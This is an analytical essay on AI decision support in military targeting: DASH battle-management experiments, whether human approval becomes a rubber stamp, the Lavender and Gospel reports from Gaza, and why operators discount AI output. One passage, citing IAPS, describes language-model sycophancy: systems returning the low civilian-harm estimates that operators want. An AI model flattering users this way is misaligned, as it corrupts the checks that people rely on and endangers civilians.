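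The officials' case depends on people being trained, and training appears to lag behind access. According to Stanley, GenAI.mil, which gives staff general-purpose AI models, has more than 1.2 million users and has trained just over 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users. GenAI.mil is not a targeting system, so a much larger share of the officers who approve strikes may be trained, but Stanley gave no training figure for Maven's more than 50,000 users.

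### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested the argument more directly, in two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat, and assessors compare the results with those of people working without the tools. Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for an Air Force wing, reported most of the published results.

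In the first experiment, participants had to decide what could and should be done about an object on the battlefield (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The second was about choosing a weapon for a known target (U.S. Department of War, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The third required a full plan, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). A follow-up called MASH joined the three tasks together (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) covers the latest sprint.

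| Experiment | Teams | Speed | Options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025: possible actions | 5 | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025: weapon for a target | 7 | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy on par with people; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025: full plan | 7 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | Several per problem; no count published | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
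| MASH, reported June 2026: all three tasks | 7 | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's estimate | More in the second week; no count published | No share published |
| DASH, July 2026: actions and plans | No number published | No figure published | No figure published | No figure published |

Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic about DASH 2 than the official release. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three, but that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.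 He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to improve. He said that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to make sure the plans were workable.

The apparent improvement in DASH 3 comes from comparing the best tool with typical human performance, which favours the software. The release gives neither an average for the other tools nor the number of plans judged. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools no longer made the infrared mistake. In DASH 1, the battle managers always worked without the tools first and then with them on a similar scenario, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Practice could also explain some of the gain reported by the MASH captain, who compared his team's work with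 its own performance a week earlier.

The 97% figure also makes it harder to argue that the human veto makes the arrangement safe. By the rule for useful overrides, when 97% of plans are viable, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of bad plans they reject is more than 32 times the share of good plans they reject. The people in this experiment produced viable plans less than half the time, but reviewing a plan is easier than writing one, and an operator can repair a plan instead of rejecting it. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. However, none of the published figures measures how well people spotted the bad plans.

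### Whether saved time becomes better judgement

The speed of a decision process isn't evidence that its decisions are correct, because a staff that approved every recommendation unread could look faster than one that checked them all.

AI recommendations can still save time when an officer has to check them. Suppose that 70% of machine plans are viable, that an officer needs four minutes to check each one and that the check never fails. On average, the officer will find a viable plan after checking 1.4 of them, which takes just under six minutes. That is still much quicker than the 16 minutes people needed in DASH 2, although checking cuts the advantage from 120-fold to less than threefold. The extra options matter less than officials imply. Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, which is more than a commander can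 use to attack one target.

A headquarters can use the time AI saves for checking, but it can also cut staff or attack more targets. In the 18th Airborne Corps comparison, the saving was in staff, while in operations against Iran, officials point to the number of targets. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSET warns that organisations that misunderstand what AI can do may make hasty or under-resourced decisions.

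A faster process also has to be more accurate to keep the daily number of mistakes constant. If a force carries out 100 strikes a day and 3% are wrongful, it makes three such mistakes a day. At 1,000 strikes a day, the rate would have to fall to 0.3% to keep the number at three. Proponents can fairly answer that the force may have to hit the same targets eventually, so a quicker campaign would change when the mistakes happen, not how many there are. That answer fails if the software's speed leads commanders to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone.

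### The cost of deciding slowly

Proponents reply that slow decisions also cause deaths, which critics of fast decisions overlook when they count mistakes. While staff deliberate, a missile crew can fire and drive away. Thirteen US service members died in the Iran campaign, and US and partner air defences intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles aimed at US forces, Israel and Arab states, by Cooper's count. Every launcher destroyed early leaves fewer missiles to intercept. Ten days into the war, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90%. Fast targeting could explain these declines, but Iran may also have been saving or running out of weapons, and nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed.

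Delay can endanger civilians on the other side too, because information goes out of date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian will walk into a target area. The chance that someone has arrived is 26% if the strike comes 30 minutes after the last look, but 2% if it comes after two minutes. Faster approval helps, although a final look just before the strike would give the same protection even if approval had been slow.

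Kahn and colleagues add that rejecting a correct machine output can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. They cite the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its crew overrode a correct identification.

The argument from delay is strongest for targets that move or are about to fire, and much weaker for buildings. More than 1,450 of the strikes on Iran, or over a tenth, hit weapons factories, which would still have been there an hour later. The school in Minab had been on its site for years. A commander could therefore use the fastest available process against missile launchers and still require a fresh check of every building.

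## The case that human approval becomes a formality

A fresh check of every building protects civilians only if the person doing it can find a mistake and stop the strike. Critics of AI-assisted targeting say that people who approve strikes often can't do either. Several critics spoke on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists among the witnesses Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an applied ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.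 Mysyshyn argued that an approval button does not by itself prove effective human control.

Operators can formally accept, revise or reject the software's recommendations, as Amoroso and colleagues point out. Critics argue that this power means little if operators have no time to examine the case, no information except the software's, or no real freedom to refuse. Approval gives a person control only if they would have rejected a wrong recommendation.

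A record of approvals can't show whether that condition holds, because as long as the recommendations are right, an officer who studies every case leaves the same record as one who studies none.

### Too many cases for each reviewer

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. If one person spent 30 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews would take 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. At four hours per target, they would take 4,000 hours, or 500 people.

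The table gives the number of people who would have to be reviewing at any one time.

| Pace | 30 minutes per target | Four hours per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 21 | 167 |
| 1,000 targets, with review spread over 48 hours | 11 | 84 |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 105 | 834 |
| 1,000 targets every hour | 500 | 4,000 |

Critics often express the problem as seconds per decision. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, divides the first day by its thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* applies the same method to an Air Force ambition of 1,000 targets an hour and gets under four seconds. Both figures apply only if one officer handles every target in turn. If ten officers share the approvals, each has over 14 minutes per target at the first pace and 36 seconds at the second.

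Staff prepare many targets in advance, so this arithmetic doesn't show that anyone rushed on 28 February. Former military leaders and experts interviewed by Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said Central Command maintains a target list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers normally look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Four thousand hours is about two years' work for one analyst, so a large staff could easily have done that much checking before the war. The pace also fell after the first day. Central Command's total of more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days averages about 355 a day, and eight people on duty around the clock could give each one half an hour.

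An investigator judging whether the reviews were adequate would need to know when a person last looked at each target, for how long and with what information. Early review helps only while its conclusions remain true, and at Minab they did not. It can't help with targets that staff discover during the fighting. Albergotti reports that military AI is currently designed mostly for unknown or moving targets, so reviewers are likely to have the least time to check the targets for which they rely on AI most.

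Faster software puts more pressure on reviewers unless the force adds more of them. Language models raised the number of targets from 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Katrina Manson. At that pace, the 21 reviewers who had 30 minutes per target would have six minutes. Manson also described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is an account of one soldier, who may have come to trust the system because it was usually right, but someone who accepts targets that way is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

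### An output that frames the question

An AI output can also narrow the decision before the commander starts to think about it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander looking at a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The AI highlights one building. The commander is still free to refuse, but she is now deciding whether to approve that building rather than which structure, if any, to target.

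The highlight can also reverse the burden of proof. An officer looking at an unmarked map needs a reason to attack a building, but once the building is highlighted, they may feel that they need a reason to object. If they find none in the time available, they approve. The law requires the opposite starting point for a place such as a school, which it presumes to be in civilian use.

More time won't necessarily correct this. An officer who has an hour, but only the images and records the software used, may spend the hour confirming the software's answer.

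AI recommendations also leave out some considerations. Under British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. The article gives the example of an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths. Staff have positively identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within permitted limits. But he is also in contact with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. A list ranked by military importance would put him near the top. An officer asked only to confirm his identity and the estimate of civilian harm could do both correctly and still make a serious mistake by approving the strike.

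Critics can accept that a person remains involved and still argue that the person has lost influence. A policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), describes agency (the ability to make choices and act) as distributed between people and machines, with some arrangements giving more of it to people and others more to machines. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* compares the commander to a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo and score are increasingly decided elsewhere.

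Human staff also frame decisions. A briefer who presents only one option narrows the commander's choice as much as software that highlights a building. But she can ask the briefer what he left out and why, and can usually expect an answer. Whether the software can provide this information depends on how its developers built it.

### Searches that return only support

Sometimes the operator starts with a suspicion, and the software makes it look well founded. Andrew Moore, a former director of AI at Google Cloud who became Central Command's first AI adviser, gave a hypothetical example in an interview published in November 2026. A soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he has 15,000 supporting items, but the house may be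 entirely the wrong target.

The example comes through the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in criticising US targeting. Moore does not oppose military AI. When Central Command hired him, he told Fox News that the aim was to help leaders make decisions, not to decide for them.

In a large enough collection of data, a search for support will find some for almost any suspicion. Suppose the system searches 1.5 million records, and 1% of them appear to fit the suspicion by coincidence. It would then return 15,000 items that seem to support a false suspicion about a house, and every item could be accurate.

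Bayes' rule shows that such a list may be weak evidence. Suppose a search would produce at least 15,000 items for 95% of hostile houses and 90% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the soldier's suspicion had a 5% chance of being right before the search, it has a 5.3% chance afterwards. He will probably feel much surer than that. The Young Journalists Club's commentary adds that many of the items may come from the same original source, so they would not be independent confirmations.

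Language models have a related weakness called *sycophancy*, a tendency to give answers that the user seems to want. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that operators may receive welcome answers, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. In its scenario, an analyst asks the system to regenerate strike options when a target is about to move. Even without sycophancy, repeated requests can produce a wrongly low estimate by chance. If each estimate independently has a 10% chance of being wrongly low, the chance that at least one of five is wrongly low is 41%. An analyst who stops at the first estimate below the permitted limit is no longer using the estimates as a check.

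Moore's case is hypothetical, and analysts looked for confirmation of their own theories long before they had AI. But the search took longer then, and they had far fewer documents to show a doubtful commander.

### Loss of skill and responsibility

Analysts learn what an ordinary farmyard looks like from the air by watching many of them. If software watches the footage and people see only the frames it flags, new analysts won't acquire this knowledge and experienced ones may lose it, a process called *deskilling*. A force can lengthen its review times immediately, but it may need years to replace lost expertise.

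Language models could weaken analysts' skills in other ways. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that text produced with these models loses signs of who wrote it, which readers need to evaluate it. He also thinks the models' orderly style of reasoning can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. The article cites researchers at the Wharton business school who found that people using language models spend less and less time checking results or using their own judgement. This finding is suggestive, but people who approve strikes work under different rules and face much graver consequences. Dehghani argues his point about intuition without measuring the effect, and intuition can also be wrong.

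*Moral deskilling* is a similar loss of the ability to judge whether an attack is justified. Officers practise this judgement when they weigh civilian lives against a military advantage, hear a colleague object and later learn what the strike did. An officer who only approves finished estimates gets less practice.

People may also feel less responsible for the result. Wilkins's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warning that greater reliance on AI reduces people's lives to "blips and data points on a screen". Colleagues can also leave responsibility to each other. An analyst may forward a doubtful target because the commander will check it, and the commander may approve it because the analyst and the software already have.

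Human approval may not inevitably become a formality. War on the Rocks points out that commanders risk their careers, and potentially their liberty, if they get a strike wrong, which gives them a strong motive to check. Earlier technology took over military skills without obvious harm to judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the shift from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate release points, to satellite-guided bombs that needed only coordinates. Few people would want bombardiers to do those sums by hand again, because the machines do them better. Deskilling is a more serious concern for tasks that machines do not do better, such as deciding whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths it would cause.

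### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. An AI system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. The Israeli military has publicly described using the Gospel to produce targets quickly, but how it used Lavender is much more contested.

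The main account is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Responsible Statecraft, citing the magazine, describes approvals that took only a few seconds. According to Project Ploughshares, some targeting decisions reportedly took as little as 20 seconds, and the human only confirmed that the person was male. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

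The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts conflict over what the system did, but less over review, because officers under pressure could spend 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent. Records of how long each review lasted and which sources the reviewer opened could settle the dispute over review, but neither side has published any.

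The reported error rate may matter more than how many seconds each review took. According to +972, commanders authorised wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If that is right, commanders knew of the errors and accepted them. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations would include about 100 people wrongly marked as militants. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is male would miss every man among them, however carefully he looked.

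### Whether command policy is to blame

If these reports are accurate, people chose both the short reviews and the acceptable error rate. Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can therefore blame rushed approval on command policy, since a commander with the same software could order half-hour reviews. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that AI does the initial screening in the Iran campaign so analysts can focus on verification.

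Other evidence also points to commanders. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the thousand targets of the first day need not have been the result of AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, who also testified at the September hearing, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, outdated intelligence rather than AI probably caused the Minab strike, so that case does not show that AI corrupts approval either.

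The reply works well against the complaint about workload, which a commander can fix with more reviewers or fewer strikes. It is weaker against the complaints about highlighted buildings and one-sided searches, which can mislead even an officer with plenty of time. AI also changes which orders are possible, since a commander can't demand 1,000 new targets a day from a staff that can find only 50. Feldstein told O'Connor that forces currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Commanders chose that aim, but they could not have pursued it on the same scale without the software.

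War on the Rocks goes further and argues that AI differs from earlier military technology because it "reaches the verdict itself". This assumes what the critics need to prove, since the software in a decision-support system reaches the verdict only if the person's approval is a formality.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would insert known non-targets into an exercise and vary the time allowed and whether reviewers see an AI recommendation. Suppose reviewers without AI catch 20 of 100 non-targets when given one minute per target and 70 when given 30 minutes. If reviewers with AI achieve the same results, the time limit is the problem, and command policy can fix it. If they catch only 30 when given 30 minutes, the recommendation is impairing their judgement. Their ability to refuse needs a separate test, because an officer who spots an error may still approve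 the target if refusals damage careers.

Evidence from real operations would require logs of what the AI recommended for each strike, what the reviewer opened and how long the review took. Investigators could then compare headquarters that use the same software under different rules. Such records may not exist even for past strikes under investigation. According to a separate Tech Policy Press article, the US Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

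## Why operators disregard AI output that conflicts with what they see

Some operators ignore AI recommendations, although critics of human approval fear that operators accept too many. Others argue that operators can be right to ignore the software, however accurate it usually is.

This view rests on the difference between a system's average accuracy and its accuracy in a particular case. Suppose a system classifies 95 out of 100 buildings correctly, and all five errors come from outdated records. An operator who has just driven past one of those five and seen children in the yard knows the record is wrong, so the system's 95% accuracy is no reason to trust it about that building. An operator can even be right to ignore an output without considering it, for instance after finding mud on the camera lens.

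### Facts the system lacks

The simplest reason operators disregard AI output is that they can see the situation for themselves. If software labels an object in a shepherd's hands as a rifle, a sentry who has watched him steer sheep with it for ten minutes has no reason to defer to the label. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that people often prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. They offer this as one explanation for why AI labels made no detectable difference to cadets' decisions to shoot in an Australian experiment.

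Operators have less reason to disregard AI output because of what they see when the software works from the same imagery, though they may still interpret that imagery better. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Those figures may not describe the current version of Maven.

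Old or missing data is another cause. Reuters found that the school in Minab had its own website and was active on social media. A resident or an analyst with an internet connection could have corrected the target record. But operators can discount an old record only if they know it is old, and a symbol on a map may look the same whether someone checked it yesterday or ten years ago. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for human review. Such checks would remove some good reasons for ignoring the software.

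### Conditions unlike the training data

An image-recognition model learns which visual patterns go with which labels. If most of its training pictures show vehicles on bright sand, it may depend on sharp shadows and strong contrast, which snow or fog removes. The model will still produce a label. Its confidence score comes from the same learned patterns, so the score can stay high while accuracy falls.

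A former Pentagon official who worked on Project Maven told CSIS that a model built on clear desert images performs worse in a snowy landscape. Latent AI, a company that sells adaptable military AI, quotes the remark on its web page *AI Under Fire*. In 2021, a US Air Force general described a more extreme case, in which an experimental targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions although its own confidence estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

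Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to the same Pentagon data. An overall average hides this drop. For example, if a quarter of cases came from bad conditions, Maven could average 60% by being right 30% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the rest. An operator who sees fog therefore has reason to trust Maven's label less than the average would suggest. Human analysts presumably do worse in fog too, but the report gives no separate figure for them.

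Enemy behaviour can have the same effect as weather. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. Current systems also struggle to track soldiers in woodland, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025). A pilot could reasonably rely on a tool over open fields but ignore it at the edge of a forest.

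Developers can update a model when conditions change, but the operator has to work with the old one until they do. MeriTalk (2024) reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps said in August 2024 that his staff tested Maven's algorithms every 90 days and asked technology companies to "retool" them. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that during these checks colleagues watched analysts confirm labels such as "tank", that the results were passed on as feedback, and that Cogbill gave Maven a C. On a 90-day cycle, a unit that noticed new enemy camouflage on day ten might wait 80 days for a fix, and ignoring the affected labels until then could be sensible.

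Some parts of the US military could already update models faster than the 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day cycle, though it is unclear whether the corps still uses that cycle. In autumn 2023, the US Navy cut the time needed to update target-recognition models on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The Army is building a test environment to detect when models drift out of tolerance and to return corrected versions to units, according to NTSA, a US training and simulation association. The software is also more widely used now. CSET reports that US combatant commands around the globe have adopted systems such as Maven, so the models have to work in far more kinds of terrain and weather than one corps encounters in its exercises.

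### False alarms and hidden reasons

Each false alarm takes up an operator's time and gives them reason to doubt the next one. A speaker in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* had talked to every branch of the Ukrainian military, and all of them said they did not yet trust the technology. The speaker attributed this to the number of mistakes and false positives.

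An operator can trust an AI system's flags less and still look at them. Suppose one flag in ten marks a real missile launcher, and a quick look is enough to tell which. Looking is worthwhile as long as missing a launcher is more than ten times as bad as a wasted look. Even if the system hasn't changed, there is a 12% chance that the next 20 flags will all be false. Such a run can make looking seem pointless, and an operator who gives up after it will miss the next launcher. Crews may also keep distrusting flags after an update has fixed the fault that caused the false alarms, if nobody tells them about the fix.

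Sometimes the operator can't inspect the reasons for an output. Suppose the software flags a quiet farmhouse. It might be drawing on an intercepted phone call that the operator doesn't know about, or misreading the heat of a bread oven that the operator can smell. If the screen shows only a score, the operator can't tell which. An operator who ignores the score avoids being misled by the oven's heat, but also misses any information from the call.

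*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that some users can't follow, because they lack training or time, from systems that nobody, including the developers, can fully follow. More training would help with the first kind. With the second, an operator can learn where the system tends to fail but may never learn why it gave a particular answer.

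### Liability, purpose and rules

The person who approves a strike also answers for it. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said in March 2026 that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". An officer may face a criminal investigation for approving an attack on a school, but may only have to explain a missed opportunity after refusing a valid target. The officer may therefore demand more certainty than the software offers, even if its recommendation is probably right in the officer's view.

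Liability can also lead operators to follow the AI, because an air-defence crew that ignores a correct warning may lose its ship. Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which people protect themselves from guilt by letting a machine share responsibility for a decision. An operator worried about blame will tend to avoid whichever mistake investigators can trace more easily.

Advice can also be accurate but unsuitable. Wood and Rebera use the "naked soldier", a familiar example from the ethics of war, in which a soldier has in his sights an enemy combatant who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Software that labels the combatant a lawful target is correct, but the soldier may still decide not to shoot. More routine mismatches arise when software doesn't reflect how a unit works. Major Jeffrey Wilson of the US Army's V Corps warned that such systems risk producing outputs that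 are "inconsistent or not actionable", according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. An example would be a supply plan that sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them.

Operators must refuse a recommendation that breaks the rules of engagement. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the US company Vals AI found leading AI systems marking civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems received the same AI-generated image. One prompt described it as a real scene with wounded people and medics, and another described it as a computer game. A test with an artificial image can't show how often a fielded targeting system would make this mistake, but it shows why an answer's fluency isn't evidence that it is lawful.

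### Causes unrelated to reliability

Some operators ignore good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Dobos and colleagues describe *familiarity bias*, a preference for tools people know well, even over new ones they accept are as good or better. Habit has a similar effect, and a crew that has always called a forward observer may never open the new display. Pride also matters, because an analyst who spent ten years learning to read aerial images may resent a program that labels them in a second.

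Such motives are hard to detect because operators can usually give a more acceptable reason. Someone who dislikes the software, for example, can cite its last false alarm. One test is whether operators use the advice more once it becomes more reliable, as they should if unreliability was their reason for ignoring it.

| Cause of disregard | Does it bear on whether the advice is right? | What should change the operator's mind |
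|---|---|---|
| Direct sight | Yes, if the operator's view is clear and current | A better view or another sensor |
| Old or missing data | Yes | A recent date on the record |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Good test results in similar conditions |
| False alarms | Yes, until the software or the setting changes | A better recent record |
| Hidden reasons | Not directly; the operator can't tell | The evidence behind the output |
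| Liability | No; it changes how much certainty the operator wants | Different consequences for each mistake |
| Purpose and rules | Often no; accurate advice can still be wrong to follow | A different mission or order |
| Habit, pride, familiarity | No | Nothing about the advice itself |

### How experienced people decide

Experienced people often settle on an action before comparing alternatives. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found this in the 1980s when they studied officers commanding firefighting crews. The researchers expected each commander to weigh two options, but most came up with only one.

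Klein calls his account of this process *recognition-primed decision-making*. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, which brings a plausible action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out, acts if it seems to work, and modifies it if it runs into trouble. The commander turns to the next most plausible action only if no easy modification works. Kahneman and Klein (2009) note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that researchers have since found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and control.

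This suggests that AI advice could also lose influence when it arrives after the operator has made a decision. A patrol leader might find a market empty at ten in the morning and recognise the signs of an ambush. She pictures her vehicles trapped in the narrow street ahead and decides to go round by the river. The software then recommends the street because it is shorter. She has already rejected that route, so she probably gives the recommendation little attention, even if it draws on a new drone image showing that the market closed for a funeral.

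An operator may also be unable to explain what alarmed her. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A supervisor who accepted only overrides with a stated reason would have dismissed some of these nurses' best judgements.

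### The argument for practical judgement

Wood and Rebera think good officers can see what matters in a situation without applying a formula. They argue that armed forces should cultivate this judgement because it can help people use systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Officers can also use it to judge the software itself. Just as an animal handler learns from small cues what a dog is about to do without knowing how its brain works, an operator can "get to know" a system, including the signs that it is near its limits.

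They also treat judgement as a limited daily resource, which fatigue, stress and inexperience use up faster. They argue that a commander should consider using an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions, and if conventional software and other people can't relieve her. In their example, an enemy is mobilising, and the commander can handle the present threat but not a second front as well. She might let the system sort surveillance data, or hand it the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. A commander who delegated no more than necessary should end the day with almost no judgement left.

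That last step is risky, because a commander who plans to finish the day exhausted will have no reserves left for a surprise attack at night. She must also estimate her own remaining capacity for judgement, since no instrument measures it, and tired people may do this badly. Wood and Rebera answer that a superior should take the decision away from someone unfit to make it, which helps if the superior is less tired and notices in time.

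Their claim that this judgement can't be written down as rules is also open to doubt. They reason that if people could codify it, they would probably have programmed it into the machines, but a neural network can learn patterns that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition depends on cues that researchers could in principle specify, as they did with the nurses. Part of an officer's advantage over the software may therefore last only until developers find the cues and collect the data.

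Frequent updates also make a system harder to get to know. An operator who has spent two months learning a model's weak points may find that next week's version fails in different situations.

### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein had spent his career studying skilled experts and Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, clear feedback.

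A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, where skill improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. But war involves many tasks, and a person can be expert in one but not another. A review they cite found expertise among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts, though the two jobs may look alike to outsiders.

The table applies their two conditions to some military tasks. The ratings are inferred from the nature of each task, because nobody appears to have measured them.

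| Task | Regular cues? | Fast, clear feedback? | Trust in intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a small attack drone onto a vehicle | Yes | Yes, often within minutes on video | High, after enough flights |
| Recognising vehicle types in images | Yes | In training; less often in operations | High for familiar types and terrain |
| Noticing that a familiar street has changed | Fairly | Sometimes | Moderate; lower after a move to a new area |
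| Identifying hostile aircraft | Fairly | In simulators; real attacks are rare | Moderate, if simulations are realistic |
| Judging a stranger's intent | Weakly | Rarely, especially after a shooting | Low |
| Forecasting an enemy's long-term strategy | Hardly | Late and ambiguous | Very low |

Tasks near the bottom matter most to the argument for practical judgement. An officer who spares the bathing soldier will never get feedback on whether that was right, so the two conditions can't be used to certify moral intuition. A force would have to assess it in other ways, for example by asking whether the officer's reasons hold up under discussion.

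Feedback can even make people trust their judgment when they shouldn't. Kahneman and Klein recall an early 20th-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if a military unit counted every man killed in a strike as a militant, its analysts would see their suspicions confirmed each time and grow more confident.

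A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found statistical methods more accurate than human experts in 63, roughly equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms do better when cues are weak, because they use those cues consistently, and when a task is so predictable that people fail mainly through inattention. But they add that an algorithm needs data from many similar past cases and reasonably stable conditions, and an enemy will try to deny it both.

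### What soldiers and developers report

There is very little public evidence of soldiers ignoring AI tools in combat. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns developers who limit what their systems may do. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that DevDroid, which makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people, offers no automatic firing option because of concerns about friendly fire. The company could enable it but first wants more feedback from ground forces. These choices show distrust of full autonomy, which isn't the same as an operator rejecting a recommendation.

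Evidence about use is less direct. A source Euromaidan Press calls Michael argued that a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the success claimed for AI guidance. Breaking Defense reported that an independent analysis of videos from Russia's Lancet drones suggested their users had switched off the AI guidance. But the videos can't show what the feature did or why users might have turned it off.

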